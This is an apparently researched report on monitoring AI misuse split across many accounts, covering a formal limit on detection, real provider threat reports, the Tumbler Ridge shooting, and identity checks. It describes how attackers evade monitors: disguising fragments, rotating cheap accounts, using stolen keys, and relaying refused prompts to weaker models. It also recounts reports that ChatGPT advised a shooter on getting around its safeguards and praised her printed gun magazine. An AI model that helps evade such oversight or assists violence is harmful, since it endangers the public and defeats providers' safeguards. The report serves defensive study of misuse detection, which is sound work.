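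A small difference between attackers and innocent users changes this, because evidence builds up over time, as in Wald's test. Khilar calculates that if a monitor knows which accounts to watch, a campaign sending 1,640 queries a week for twelve weeks could add only about 51 useful queries beyond those ordinary users would send. That would badly slow an attempt to copy a model. But a harmful task with four operations needs only four useful answers, so 51 would be enough for about a dozen such tasks.

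Blending in may also make an attack less effective. In Khilar's tests, campaigns that evaded every detector transferred at most 42% as much ability to the copy as a detectable campaign did. Sun and colleagues didn't measure an equivalent loss for harmful tasks, but only about 59% of the answers to their rewritten requests passed the tests. This suggests that disguising a request often produces a useless answer.

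The assumption that identities are free and unlinkable is pessimistic but has a long history. *Manipulation-resistant reputation* also cites Douceur's result that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, nobody can prevent one person from posing as many except under unrealistic assumptions. A provider is a central authority and can ask users to prove who they are. Attackers also make mistakes that can let a provider link their accounts, and the proof does not cover those cases. For example, *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers* quotes a provider's report of a campaign whose accounts had shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

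The tasks may favour the attacker. Programming tasks divide naturally into functions that other people also need, and the main set excludes any task with an operation that had fewer than ten innocent matches. A dangerous laboratory procedure might include a step that hardly anyone else asks about, which the provider could block while affecting few innocent requests. Sun and colleagues also assume in their model that different tasks have no operations in common. When they let tasks share 80% of their operations, the share of innocent requests blocked in order to stop every attack fell from 17.5% to 13.4%.

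The success rates also apply only to tasks the researchers already knew could work. Without a monitor, the attacker's model completed only 53% of the screened tasks, so "100% attack success" doesn't mean that an attacker can achieve every harmful goal.

Sun and colleagues also assume that the provider must allow or block a request before the user receives any of the answer. They point out that checking the answer means either making the user wait or releasing the beginning before the check is complete. Some monitors, such as TurnGate, make the user wait. Reading the answer doesn't tell the provider who will combine it with others, but it does let the provider remove or weaken a dangerous detail. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't cover that kind of partial answer.

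The 1% cap is also a policy choice, and its effect on innocent users depends on how many of them make matched requests. In one of the paper's simulations, matched requests were 0.061% of all innocent requests, so blocking 25.5% of them would block about 155 innocent requests per million. In another, they were about 5%, and the same policy would block nearly 13,000 per million.

Sun and colleagues object that this way of counting understates a policy's burden on legitimate users, because a provider can dilute it by including unrelated traffic. The refusals would fall heavily on people such as security engineers, who could lose a quarter of their legitimate answers on some subjects. A provider might still accept that to prevent a mass-casualty attack, but it would be hard to justify to prevent petty fraud.

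### How other monitors can succeed despite these limits

The cross-account experiments mostly tested whether a monitor can distinguish an attack from ordinary traffic, such as the general coding and web conversations that Brown and colleagues used. Sun and colleagues tested the harder task of distinguishing an attacker from a non-attacker who wants the same thing. Their monitors did much better at separating the protected operations from ordinary requests, where five of eight scores reached an AUC of at least 0.97.

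Retries made attackers easier to catch in the cross-account experiments but help them in Sun and colleagues' model. The difference comes from what innocent users do. Each repeated attempt is further evidence of an attack if few innocent users send anything similar, but repetition provides little evidence if many send the same requests and also try again after a refusal.

In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) derived a limit on the usable wordings left to an attacker. TwinGate blocks a fragment that is too close to an earlier one from the same task, so each new fragment must avoid all the previous ones. If every earlier fragment rules out 30% of the remaining usable wordings, only about 2% are left by the twelfth fragment. The calculation assumes that these exclusions are roughly independent, and it places no limit on how many innocent requests might fall in the excluded area.

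The monitors that read a single conversation don't conflict with the proof either, because their input is already grouped, and the proof assumes it isn't. When every fragment comes from one visible user, the linkable group and the access coalition are the same.

### Ways around the limit

Sun and colleagues name several ways to escape the limit, each of which gives the provider new information or restricts what the attacker can do:

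- **Reliable linkage.** If the provider can connect an attacker's accounts, it can count their answers together without combining those of strangers. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) relies on the same condition in its work on manipulation by groups of accounts. Its method needs persistent, linkable identities and may fail when identities are disposable.
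- **A cost for new identities.** Fees, rate limits or a waiting period would restrict how many fresh accounts an attacker can use. The cost would have to be high, because attacks on the unseen families needed only about 3.5 accounts on average when nothing blocked them. At $20 per account, that is $70.
- **Scoped authorisation.** The provider could supply certain operations only to users with permission for a particular purpose. A hospital's security team might receive help testing the hospital's own systems, while an unknown account would not.
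- **Control over how answers are used.** A provider that runs the code itself, with restricted tools and no access to outside systems, can prevent some harmful combinations even after the model has produced every part. This doesn't work for knowledge that a person can simply read and remember.

These measures also make access harder for innocent users, and attackers will try to get around them. For example, a student without a credit card might be unable to open an account, while a criminal could buy one.

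## What providers' reports and known cases show

Sun and colleagues assume in their proof that nothing in the provider's log connects an attacker's accounts. Real attackers often leave evidence that connects their accounts, and providers describe some of it in threat reports about users they have banned. For example, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Violent attacks leave a fuller record because police, lawyers and journalists also investigate them. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the company's decisions in a letter to the Canadian government (O'Leary, 2026).

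| Case | What the user asked for | What linked the activity | Timing of the flag | What the provider did | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas explosion, January 2025 | Information about explosives | Police investigation afterwards | No known flag before the explosion | Assisted police | Police, OpenAI |
| False job applications, reported February 2025 | CVs and cover letters for invented applicants | Methods resembling known North Korean schemes | After some users seemed to have jobs | Banned accounts | OpenAI |
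| Espionage campaign GTG-1002, September 2025 | Small parts of computer intrusions | A ten-day investigation | After a few intrusions had succeeded | Banned accounts, warned victims | Anthropic |
| Copying by three AI laboratories, reported February 2026 | Reasoning, coding and tool use | Network addresses, payment methods, timing, request metadata | One campaign was still running | Added detectors and sign-up checks | Anthropic |
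| Data theft and extortion, 2026 | Help with break-ins and bulk theft | Shared methods and goals | After thefts had succeeded | Disrupted the activity, shared intelligence | Anthropic |
| Tumbler Ridge, first account | Reportedly, scenarios of mass killing | Automated flag on one account | Eight months before the attack | Banned it, did not tell police | O’Leary, news reports |
| Tumbler Ridge, second account | Reportedly, firearms and mass shootings | The shooter's name, made public after the attack | After the attack | Gave it to police | O’Leary, news reports |

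### Split tasks in real attacks

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, describes the best-known real use of decomposition, a campaign Anthropic labels GTG-1002. The operators, who Anthropic believes were sponsored by the Chinese state, had Claude do most of the hacking in small tasks that looked harmless out of context. They also pretended to be doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it found them. The attackers had tried to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded with a few.

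The flag came too late for the few targets that had already been breached. It may have come in time for the others, although nobody knows how many of those break-ins would have succeeded. A provider could count the whole campaign as one attack that it caught late, or count by target and report two dozen attacks stopped early.

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic found that every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals, had since adopted the same method.

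One group in northern Yemen split its work across separate conversations, as in the *Magnet* experiment. unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the same report, says the group used Claude to write guidance and flight-control code for missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked some requests but let others through, and the group test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, and Anthropic found no evidence of a working weapon. It is unclear whether blocking requests or flaws in the group's engineering did more to limit the harm.

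Other attacks happen too fast for an overnight review to stop them. Anthropic describes hackers it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. In one breach of a software company, they went from first access to bulk theft within hours. In another, they started with a single stolen developer token and had full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

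The same hackers stole API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software to an AI provider. They used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Every request made with a stolen key appears to come from the customer it was stolen from. A monitor assessing that account could mix the hackers' requests with the innocent customer's own, and banning the account would cut off both.

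A late flag is more useful when the harm is ongoing. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts whose users were applying for remote jobs under false identities. Some of them seemed to have been hired already. The bans came too late to prevent that, but could still make their next application harder. The practice continued, and *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, June 2025) describes bans on accounts associated with several suspected schemes of the same kind.

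### How copying campaigns spread their requests

Anthropic's February 2026 report on model copying shows in unusual detail how a provider links accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns. Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of MiniMax's requests fitted its published product plans. None of the three companies had publicly answered the accusations when TechInformed reported them.

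Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic wrote that it could observe the campaign from data collection to the launch of MiniMax's model, which suggests that detection did not end the campaign immediately. Banning accounts had a limited effect because the services that resold access to Claude replaced each banned account with a new one. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers.

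Later campaigns differed greatly in how many requests they sent through each account. According to unwire.hk, Anthropic attributed over 3.4 million exchanges through 273 fake accounts to the Chinese company Z.ai, or about 12,500 per account. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers* cites a relay of customers' requests, which Anthropic attributed to Moonshot, that averaged only about 56 requests per account over ten days, or fewer than six a day. A monitor that judges one account at a time could easily notice the first pattern but might miss the second.

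In a CNBC interview reported in Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*, Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, named two warning signs: accounts that send thousands of requests instead of a few dozen, and large numbers of new accounts appearing at the same time. Only the second sign would be much help against accounts that send 56 requests each.

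Detection has not kept these campaigns small. The largest in Anthropic's September report, which the company attributed to Alibaba, collected over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods have reduced the amount of data copiers obtain by about 90% to 99%. Even a 99% reduction would leave a campaign of Alibaba's size with about 1.5 million exchanges, ten times what Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. The estimate also depends on Anthropic recognising the copying that remains. If some copiers have learned to blend in, the copying it misses could be counted as part of the reduction.

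### Clues from outside the conversations

OpenAI's investigators have often linked accounts through evidence that a monitor reading prompts would not have. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a phishing case in which someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. In a malware case, OpenAI (2025) connected several accounts to one Russian-speaking operator, partly because the users posted evidence of their work in a criminal group's Telegram channel.

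Users sometimes revealed their operations to the model. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group that used ChatGPT to pose as Americans in social media comments. The group also asked ChatGPT to edit internal work reports that described its methods for avoiding detection by social media companies. OpenAI's investigators then found the comments on X, where they had attracted little attention. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* describes a similar case that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, in which the operators used ChatGPT to write internal reports that named their front organisation.

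These clues are good evidence that several accounts belong together, but many appear only after the harm has begun. An email address can connect an account to a phishing campaign only once someone has sent the phishing messages. Investigators can't find propaganda on X until it is public. A person planning an attack alone may leave no public trace until the attack.

Attackers also use several companies' models, so no provider has all of their requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) describes an intermediary service that automatically passed any prompt Claude rejected to models with weaker safeguards. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request sent through this service for help with a grant application for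 work to make chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system.

Anthropic banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the requests. The operator later returned under new identities. In October 2025, OpenAI reported in another edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that a probable Russian influence operation had also returned. If a provider can't connect the new account to the old one, its monitor has to start collecting evidence from scratch.

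Sometimes a provider can link a user's queries but still can't tell what the user intends. Singh also describes a researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu. Anthropic had plenty of evidence about what this person was doing, but the same research could help scientists recognise dangerous strains in nature or help someone create one. The work seemed to be at an early planning stage, and Anthropic's classifiers had kept the researcher from using its more capable models. Anthropic banned the account even though the researcher's purpose was uncertain.

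### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed five students and a teacher before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

OpenAI had banned one of her ChatGPT accounts in June 2025, eight months before the shooting. According to O'Leary, an automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. They decided she had broken the rules but found no "credible and imminent planning", which was OpenAI's threshold for contacting the police. The company told the police about the account only after the shooting.

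The magazine *Mother Jones* later reported that she had asked for advice about mass killings targeting a real, well-known shopping mall. CityNews' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) notes that the magazine did not disclose its sources and that OpenAI had not responded to questions about the article.

People disagree about how OpenAI made its decision. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reported that the company confirmed staff had considered a referral to the police. Lawsuits by people present at the shooting allege that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the team responsible for public relations and policy overruled them.

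In *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denies that the head of the public relations and policy team took part in the decision or that public relations influenced it. In the quoted remarks, Kwon does not address whether the investigators had recommended telling the police.

#### The second account

After the ban, Van Rootselaar used a second account. OpenAI already had a system for recognising banned users who return, but it did not detect her. O'Leary wrote that the company found the account only after the shooter's name became public, and then gave it to the police.

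*Mother Jones* also reported on conversations from the months after the ban. According to Western Standard's *Tumbler Ridge shooter allegedly used ChatGPT to alter gun parts*, the shooter began asking ChatGPT in September 2025 about a gun magazine she was making with a 3D printer. Over the following months she also discussed explosives and violent fantasies about mass shootings. OpenAI had closed her first account in June, so these conversations presumably took place on the second. CityNews relays *Mother Jones*' claim that ChatGPT advised her on how to get around its safeguards. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026) adds that ChatGPT praised the gun magazine and later suggested how to make it work better.

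If these reports are accurate, the provider had about five months to link the account banned for discussing mass killing to the one later used to ask about making gun parts. Many people who ask about gun parts are hobbyists, so the questions would have been much weaker evidence of a threat without the earlier ban. Linking the accounts would have let reviewers consider the ban and the questions together.

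#### An early flag without effective action

OpenAI's first flag came before the attack, which counts as a success by the standard that Brown and colleagues set in 2025. But that standard is meant for tasks that an attacker can't complete without the model's answers, and a person who has a gun can carry out a shooting without asking ChatGPT anything else. The ban removed one source of advice, which the attacker regained by using another account, and it didn't alert anyone who might have intervened in person.

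Police said in January 2025 that the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI responded that the model had given him publicly available information and warnings against illegal activity. Neither police nor OpenAI said his queries had been flagged before the explosion, so earlier detection might have helped, though questions with publicly available answers may have given a monitor little evidence of a threat.

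In the Tumbler Ridge case, little would have changed if OpenAI had first flagged the shooter a week or a month earlier. It needed to recognise her when she returned, or to tell the police in June. Even a referral might not have prevented the shooting, because the outcome would have depended on what the police found and what the law allowed them to do.

#### What OpenAI and the authorities changed

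In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria for contacting the police. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before reviewers could refer the case, and she wrote that under the new criteria the company would have reported the account it banned in June. She also promised better detection of returning users, regular reviews of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems and a direct contact for Canadian police.

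OpenAI had worked with outside experts on the criteria "several months" before the letter. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and received no answer (*OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*). If OpenAI changed its criteria before 10 February, applying them to accounts it had already banned could have sent this case to the police in time. In March, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked for such a recheck of every message OpenAI had flagged in the past year, Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*.

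OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes a process closer to user-level detection. Human reviewers consider a flagged conversation alongside relevant patterns of behaviour over time. When OpenAI bans someone, it may also ban their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The post gives no figures for how often this works. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier called the apology "grossly insufficient", according to DW.

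Canada responded largely by putting pressure on OpenAI. The Logic reported that federal ministers summoned the company's safety team to Ottawa and threatened to impose changes through new bills on privacy and online harms. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet policy clinic, describes talks about letting Canadian experts judge whether flagged conversations should go to the police. British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman, as did survivors and witnesses. In September, after the first *Mother Jones* article, the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make it easier to hold companies and individuals responsible for what an AI system does.

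The RCMP were still investigating that month. In November, after her party lost the provincial election, Sharma urged the incoming government to continue the lawsuit and the campaign to change the Criminal Code.

### Which cases become public

Threat reports cover only the attackers whom a provider caught and chose to write about. Anthropic warns that the cases in its September report are the most notable and novel it had found, not typical misuse. Such cases show that a provider can sometimes find people who split up tasks or use many accounts, but not how often it succeeds. A provider that catches 50 operations has a recall of about 90% if it missed six others and 10% if it missed 450.

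Larger samples have the same problem. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. These accounts can show which methods caught attackers use, but attackers who used better methods may be missing from the sample. The sample also doesn't show how many harmless security researchers the same safeguards flagged. The 832 accounts are a small fraction of all the accounts Anthropic banned, which numbered 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 alone, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

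A published case may not be evidence that automated monitoring works. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists the company's detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information as sources of leads. If a partner's tip led investigators to an account, the case shows that they could confirm a suspicion, but not that a monitor would have found the account among millions of others without the tip.

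How quickly providers detect harmful users is even harder to judge. A researcher would need the dates of the first harmful request, the flag and the ban, and the number of useful answers the attacker received in between. OpenAI's June 2026 report on Chinese influence operations gives neither the number of accounts nor the time from first request to ban. CNA reports that an Iranian operation in OpenAI's October report placed nearly 100 articles between July 2025 and October 2026. Those dates show how long the propaganda kept appearing, but not how long OpenAI took to notice the accounts.

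News coverage has the opposite bias. Reporters and courts examined OpenAI's handling of Van Rootselaar's accounts because eight people died. If a ban or a call to the police has ever led someone to abandon an attack, the public may never have heard about it. The public may also never hear about a second account that a provider failed to link to the first if the owner never hurt anyone.

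## How a provider ties queries to one person

OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account, but she kept using ChatGPT through a second one. Bans apply to accounts, and most user-level monitors also store history by account. To ban or monitor a person across accounts, the provider has to trace each request to that person through a series of links, any of which can fail.

### From a request to a person

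Suppose an employee of an insurance company types a question into a chatbot that the company built on an OpenAI model. The company's software sends the question to OpenAI along with the company's API key. OpenAI can tell which employee asked only if the company includes an identifier for that employee.

| Link | What the provider has to go on | How it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Request to login or API key | The password, key or session sent with the request | Someone steals or shares it |
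| Login or key to account | Email address, payment details, network addresses | One person opens several accounts |
| Account to end user | A label from the app's developer, if there is one | The developer leaves it out or changes it |
| End user to person | An identity document, if anyone asked for one | Someone borrows, buys or forges a document |

Someone who logs in to ChatGPT or Claude directly is usually the end user, so the third link hardly matters. If a provider allows access without a login, it may have only a network address and a browser cookie. Everyone in a library can share one network address, and a user can delete a cookie in seconds.

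Judging queries account by account hides evidence when one person uses several accounts and creates false suspicion when several people share one. Resellers cause both problems. The services that resold access to Claude spread each customer's requests over thousands of accounts, and each account could contain requests from strangers.

### What depends on the app's developer

OpenAI lets developers who build apps on its models give each end user a stable ID, called a safety identifier. The developer chooses the ID, such as a hash of the user's email address, and sends it with every request. If the requests under one ID look like a possible violation, OpenAI may hold back the answer while it runs more checks. If it is highly confident of a violation, it blocks that ID from its models. According to its documentation, OpenAI currently takes these steps in response to suspicious biology and chemistry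 requests.

Without these IDs, OpenAI has to act against the developer's whole organisation. When the organisation repeatedly reaches a high risk threshold, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, it cuts off access, usually after seven days. An attacker who needs 12 answers could finish long before that. With an ID, OpenAI can withhold an answer from one user without cutting off everyone else.

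The IDs do not carry over automatically between APIs or sessions. A developer whose app writes text, draws pictures and holds spoken conversations has to send the same ID separately with each image request and each new voice session. If the developer leaves it out of the image requests, OpenAI can trace those requests to the app but not to the user. If someone uses two apps whose developers give that person different IDs, they appear to be two people.

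OpenAI recommends these IDs but doesn't require them. Developers have a reason to use them, since they could otherwise lose their access because of one bad user, but a careless developer can easily make the IDs useless. If an app generates a new ID for every session, OpenAI can't use the IDs to link a returning user's sessions. An app that sends the same ID for everyone makes its users look like one person, and OpenAI could block them all because of one.

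A dishonest developer could defeat a monitor that looked only at IDs by inventing a new ID for every request. But OpenAI also counts requests by organisation, so the developer would need several organisations to avoid that count.

OpenAI also leaves it to developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. A small company with a homework app must solve the same problem that OpenAI failed to solve in the Tumbler Ridge case, probably with less information. To restore a wrongly blocked user, a developer would presumably have to issue a new ID, which rightly blocked users also want, because OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock the old one.

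### Clouds and contracts that hide the user

Many companies buy access to AI models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which puts a second company between the provider and the user. Botcrawl reported in April 2026 that OpenAI might limit its more permissive cybersecurity models on third-party platforms, where it can see less directly who is asking and why.

Anthropic can reliably link accounts on different platforms when customers apply for fewer restrictions on security work, but an attacker who is content with the standard models has no reason to apply. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, applicants who use a cloud platform must link their cloud account to an Anthropic account and run a command to prove that they control it. They can link up to ten Google projects or Amazon accounts. On one Google service, they must also turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each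 model and location they use.

Some contracts prevent user-level detection even when the provider knows who the customer is. Under zero data retention, OpenAI does not keep a business customer's prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. A related option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, also keeps them out of OpenAI's abuse logs, except for some images and files in rare cases. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its existing safety systems for zero-retention customers judged each interaction individually, though some serious risks become visible only across several.

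The same post previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related interactions. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) explains that the system would send OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal. By late November, OpenAI was telling zero-retention customers to set up the system before using GPT-6 Cyber, its specialised hacking model. Such a signal may be enough to block one customer, but it would give investigators little to compare if they suspected two customers of working together.

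Anthropic, by contrast, at first required business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days if they wanted to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, Axios reported. It has since granted some exemptions and plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. As with TwinGate's limited memory, an attacker could wait out a 30-day record unless the monitor has kept a score or summary of the older requests.

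### Who has to prove their identity

OpenAI and Anthropic ask only some users for government ID. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company does this occasionally. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes identity checks for "a few use cases", including access to certain capabilities and routine integrity checks. In Anthropic's check, the user photographs a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images.

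OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes similar checks for certain products and models, including official records and a business address for companies. Each person can verify only one account or organisation. An earlier rule was looser. According to a support message in *My API key test Null because I can’t validate org*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, an ID could be refused if it had verified another organisation within the past 90 days, so one person could verify about four organisations a year. Anthropic's help page mentions no such limit.

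The one-account rule is close to what user-level detection needs, because a banned person would have to use somebody else's ID to pass the check again. But the rule protects only access that requires the check, and OpenAI lets people who fail verification keep the access they already have.

The strictest checks apply to advanced cybersecurity work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic was giving only about 40 organisations access to its Mythos Preview model, while OpenAI planned to make its tools more widely available and require stronger verification for the more powerful ones. By December, Anthropic also had tiers of access. OpenAI's tiers are called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

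| Access tier | Who can apply | Main checks | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, companies, governments | For individuals: ID, paid plan, hardware security key | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some other models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses | Review of the organisation and its work | Fewer refusals on more models, and the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| Anthropic, Defense | Individuals and organisations | ID or business records, security controls | Malware analysis, incident response, checking of vulnerabilities |
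| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Also background checks and proof of testing work | Authorised break-in tests and the writing of attack code |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Also a review in collaboration with the US government | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids |

OpenAI has a separate special access programme for life-science work that needs a less restricted version of its services. Anthropic's biology safeguards still apply to users in its cybersecurity tiers.

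Some of these requirements strengthen the first link, between a request and the person entitled to send it. Anthropic now requires members of its programme to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and plans to stop accepting long-lived keys for Defense Access from 15 December 2026. A thief could still do a lot of damage in seven days, but would have to steal the next key to keep access. OpenAI's hardware key for individual members has a similar purpose, since nobody can copy the login stored on it.

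Verification checks can go wrong. OpenAI removed some people's access to Daybreak Blue after finding a technical fault in its verification process, and asked them to verify again.

Verified access does little to stop decomposition directly, because it controls only requests that look dangerous, but it may help indirectly. In the proof by Sun and colleagues, the provider has difficulty because innocent people send the same requests as the attacker. If most security professionals use verified accounts, fewer innocent people will send those requests from unverified ones. The provider could then refuse certain requests from unverified accounts while turning away fewer innocent people.

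That benefit depends on professionals joining, and some can't. Daybreak is not available in every region, and individuals cannot apply for the higher tiers at either company. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company also considers an applicant's legal environment and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. An independent tester whom both programmes reject will still look like an attacker.

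### What several accounts cost an attacker

In their 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues address the objection that an attacker could rotate between accounts. They reply that each new account takes money and effort, that switching accounts creates anomalies a provider can detect, and that customer-identification rules like those for banks could help identify who is behind an account.

A simple model shows how far the first of these points goes:

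cost = (answers needed / answers obtained per account before a block, rounded up) × price of an account

For a 12-part task, the cost would be:

| Answers per account before a block | Accounts needed | At $20 each | At $200 each | At $2,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | $20 | $200 | $2,000 |
| 3 | 4 | $80 | $800 | $8,000 |
| 1 | 12 | $240 | $2,400 | $24,000 |

The prices are illustrative, but $20 is a reasonable figure for a month's subscription. At that price, the attacker could ask each of the 12 questions from a different account for $240, which would hardly deter anyone planning serious harm. The attacker never needs more accounts than questions, so a better monitor can raise the total cost at most twelvefold, but making each account more expensive can raise it beyond that limit.

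Charging more would also drive away honest users. An identity check would drive away fewer of them because verifying a first account takes an honest person only a few minutes, but a second account requires another person's documents. Under OpenAI's one-account rule, an attacker who wanted 12 verified accounts would need 12 sets of stolen or forged papers or 12 willing people, any of whom might reveal the scheme.

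The cost calculation is different for campaigns that copy an AI model. If the roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in February had cost $20 each, the total would have been $480,000, or about three cents for each of the 16 million answers they received. At $200 each, it would have been $4.8 million. A company might pay even that to avoid the cost of developing the same abilities itself, but it would have more reason to look for a cheaper method. A reseller can also recover the money from its ordinary customers.

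Brown and colleagues' second point, about traces, has the same weakness. Thousands of accounts are likely to share payment methods, timing or network addresses, as the copying campaigns did. Someone who opens four accounts over two months leaves far fewer traces, and someone who returns after a ban needs only one account. Both the cost and the traces grow with the number of accounts, so the reply is more convincing for large operations than for a lone attacker with a short task.

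The paper cites Anthropic's bans in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign as evidence that action against accounts can work. Those bans came too late for the first victims, and the paper acknowledges that Anthropic did not specify how the attackers divided their activity among identities.

### What identity checks achieve in banking

Bank rules already limit attackers indirectly, because a person who pays by card usually has to get the card from a bank that has checked their identity. Brown and colleagues suggest that AI providers could adopt similar checks in the future, but leave the design of those checks to others.

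A required identity check can be nearly useless in practice. Halkina, in *Know your customer without asking too much*, recounts that Britain's financial regulator fined the online bank Monzo £21.1 million in 2025. Monzo's system had let people open accounts with Buckingham Palace as their home address. Halkina also argues that reading the chip in a passport reveals much more than a photograph of it. She has an interest in that conclusion because she works for a company that sells identity checks, but the Monzo case doesn't depend on that argument.

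Attackers can also automate their attempts to pass identity checks. Biometric Update's *Crypto pushes identity beyond KYC and into the transaction* describes a survey by Regula, another identity-verification company, in which 44% of cryptocurrency firms reported AI-assisted or automated activity by customers during these checks, compared with 31% in other sectors. Regula notes that this activity isn't necessarily fraud, since an AI agent may be acting for a real customer. The cryptocurrency firms were more worried about fraudulent documents than about deepfakes.

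Neither source measures how much more an attacker has to pay for an account that has passed a check, the most important quantity for the cost model. Halkina also cites British payment fraud losses of £1.28 billion in 2025, but that figure doesn't settle the question, because nobody knows how large the losses would have been without any checks. The evidence from banking shows that identity checks don't prevent all fraud, but not how many criminals they deter.

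A verified account can also pass to another person. Under European Union rules that apply from July 2027, banks will have to update a higher-risk customer's information at least once a year and everyone else's at least every five years. If AI providers copied that schedule, someone could buy a verified account and finish a harmful task months before the next check. A provider would do better to verify the user again when something changes, such as the user's device or login country.

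### Whether the law requires any of this

These checks are mostly the companies' own choice. According to *United States*, a November 2026 overview by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, several bills in Congress would require audits, incident reports and tests before release, but none has become law. The overview also covers state laws. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. The overview lists no duty to identify customers.

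It also does not appear in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the law firm Baker Botts' summary of a draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with members of Congress. The draft would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents. It would regulate what providers do with their models much more than whom they serve.

The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* predicts more frequent calls for mandatory identification and argues against a broad requirement. The institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts identity checks in limited cases, such as early access to the most advanced systems for use in critical areas. Its main practical objection is that regulators could not easily separate risky cybersecurity work from routine work. If the rules covered too much, companies might avoid security work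 altogether, leaving everyone less safe.

That objection has some merit. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and any clerk can tell whether a transaction is over the limit. No similar threshold separates a dangerous question about software from an ordinary one, and decomposition is designed to hide the difference. A law could avoid this problem by requiring every user of a powerful model to provide identification, but it would then apply to many people who only want help with an email.

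The institute proposes trying other measures first, including higher penalties, better-funded enforcement and stronger security practices. Stronger security would help even if no one knew who the attacker was. Penalties and enforcement depend more on identification, because the police have to find the person behind an account before anyone can be prosecuted, and both mostly take effect after the harm is done.

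### Queries that no provider receives

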